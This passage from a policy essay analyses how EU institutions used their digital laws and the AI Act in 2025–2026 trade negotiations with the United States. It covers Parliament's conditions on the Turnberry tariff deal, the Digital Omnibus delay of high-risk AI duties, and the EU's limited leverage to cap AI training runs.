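Both digital laws were still in force in June 2026, as the EU had said they would be. This is what Schelling would expect when a negotiator can't deliver a concession without a vote. But Washington was also asking about enforcement, which the Commission largely controls. It decides which companies to investigate, how long to take and how much to fine them. In September 2025 its trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine on Google for several days because of the trade talks. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA, despite the American threats.

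The EU's firmness on its digital laws may also have led to worse terms on tariffs. It gave up its industrial tariffs and accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its own exports, which few people in Europe considered a good bargain. Without the digital laws, the Americans might have asked for less on tariffs, or they might have obtained the same tariffs and looser digital rules. It is hard to tell which, because there is no earlier version of the deal to compare it with.

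### What the Parliament's delays achieved

The Turnberry deal wasn't a formal treaty, so it didn't need the Parliament's consent. But the EU sets its tariffs by law, so the Commission couldn't cut them unless the Parliament and the Council passed two regulations. Unlike Putnam's ratifiers, the Parliament could therefore amend the EU's side of the bargain.

The Parliament first suspended its work in January 2026, when Trump was threatening tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to take over Greenland. Bernd Lange, who chairs its trade committee, told Bloomberg that all partners in the deal had to respect national sovereignty (*EU Parliament Eyes Tying US Trade Deal Approval to Greenland*, 2026). Trump dropped the threat that month, but he also faced falling stock markets and European plans for retaliation, so the Parliament can't claim much of the credit. In February Lange proposed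 another freeze after an American court ruling threw Trump's tariff policy into confusion.

In March the Parliament approved the tariff cuts with conditions and then had to agree on a final text with the Council. Meanwhile, Trump threatened to raise the tariff on European cars from 15 to 25 per cent if the EU had not carried out the deal by 4 July, according to NFFS's *EU Parliament Approves Legislation Implementing U.S.-EU Turnberry Trade Framework* (2026).

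| Subject | Parliament's position in March | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| when the EU's tariff cuts expire | March 2028 | December 2029 |
| American tariffs on steel and aluminium products | the US must lower them before the EU's cuts begin | the EU's cuts begin, but the Commission can suspend them if the US has not acted by the end of 2026 |

Euronews (2026) reported that some members of the Parliament thought the conditions had become much weaker. The Parliament passed the main regulation on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions. The Council adopted both regulations later that month. Lange called the result "still far from perfect" but "considerably stronger".

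It was stronger than the Commission's original proposal, which had no expiry date. But the Parliament won these changes from the Commission and the Council, not from the United States. The Americans kept their 15 per cent tariff and didn't have to do anything before the European cuts began. The delays gave the EU a way to withdraw its concessions later, but didn't visibly improve what the United States offered in return.

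The threat of withdrawal could still bring American steel tariffs down. The Parliament or a member government can ask the Commission to suspend the EU's tariff cuts, but the Commission decides whether the Americans have broken the deal. The Commission negotiated the deal and has the most to lose if it collapses, so Washington has some reason to doubt that the Commission would suspend the cuts. According to WITA, a trade association in Washington, the Parliament's March text would also have let the Commission propose a suspension in response to "economic coercion". That could have covered tariff threats over the EU's digital rules.

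### How firm is the AI Act?

In July 2025 a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause in the AI Act's timetable, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Parliament and the Council agreed to the pause.

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. These duties apply to AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, where mistakes can do serious harm. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), companies using AI in those areas now have until 2 December 2027, an extra 16 months. Makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, an extra year.

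The EU changed the law about eight months after the Commission proposed the change. The AI Act is a much weaker commitment than the statute in Schelling's essay, which Congress could not amend in time. The Act can hold against American pressure only as long as the Commission declines to propose a change or the Parliament and the governments refuse to accept one. The 2026 amendment loosened parts of the Act but also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

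American pressure may have contributed to the delay, which the Commission proposed three months after Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions. But Lutnick was in Brussels demanding changes five days after the proposal, which would be odd if the Commission had made it to satisfy him. The Americans cared more about the DMA and the DSA, and there is no sign that they offered anything in exchange for the delay. The EU also left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American companies.

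Late technical standards explain the timing better. The Act sets general requirements for things like data quality and human oversight, and the standards detail how companies can meet them. European standards bodies were supposed to finish this work in 2025 but didn't, and they would have been late under any US president. The Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and made those the fixed dates.

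The EU could still have enforced the duties without the standards, and its worries about competitiveness help explain why it chose to wait. In September 2024, two months before Trump won re-election, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The Commission later proposed to loosen rules on companies' environmental reporting too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They got a shorter pause that covered only the high-risk duties.

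American pressure was therefore probably a minor cause. A larger role is hard to rule out, because officials who had given in to a threat would have strong reason to talk about standards instead. American technology companies also lobbied in Brussels, so pressure from industry and from Washington partly overlap.

If the Parliament loosened the Act for its own reasons, Washington has learned that European legislators have become less strict, but not that they will yield to threats. Whatever the Parliament's reasons, the Commission will find it harder in later negotiations to argue that its AI rules can't change.

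### Refusing to loosen and persuading others to tighten

The trade dispute and the convention had different results partly because the EU wanted different things from each. A strict law can help a government refuse to loosen its own rules, but it does much less to make another government adopt similar ones.

Suppose that Washington wants the EU to relax a rule on AI. The Commission would agree in return for tariff relief worth 10 points, but the Parliament must also consent and wants 30. An American offer of 20 would satisfy the Commission but fail in the Parliament, so the Parliament's vote forces Washington either to offer 30 or to accept the rule as it is.

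Now suppose that the EU wants the United States to adopt the same rule, which would leave the United States 25 points worse off. The Parliament can vow to reject any treaty that omits the rule. But if the talks fail, the United States keeps its own law and loses only the treaty's other benefits. If those are worth 5 points, it will let the talks fail. The Parliament's veto would work only if they were worth more than 25.

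The AI convention was close to this second case. The Americans had little to lose by staying out, so the EU's strict law gave them no reason to regulate their companies. The Commission could protect the AI Act from the convention but could not use the Act to make the convention stricter.

The EU can also influence foreign companies without an agreement. The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models because they wanted to do business in Europe, even though the American government had conceded nothing. Meta refused to sign.

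This method has limits that matter for advanced AI. The Act covers systems that companies put on the market or use in the EU, and it exempts military and national security uses as well as systems used only for research. A developer could train a dangerous model in Texas or Shenzhen and avoid the Act by keeping the model out of Europe. The Act places extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but it does not cap the size of training runs.

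A cap on training would therefore require a new agreement, and the EU would need something to offer that Washington or Beijing would lose if the talks failed. Its best leverage is probably the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which are essential for producing the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government licenses their export, so the Commission could not offer or withhold them on its own.
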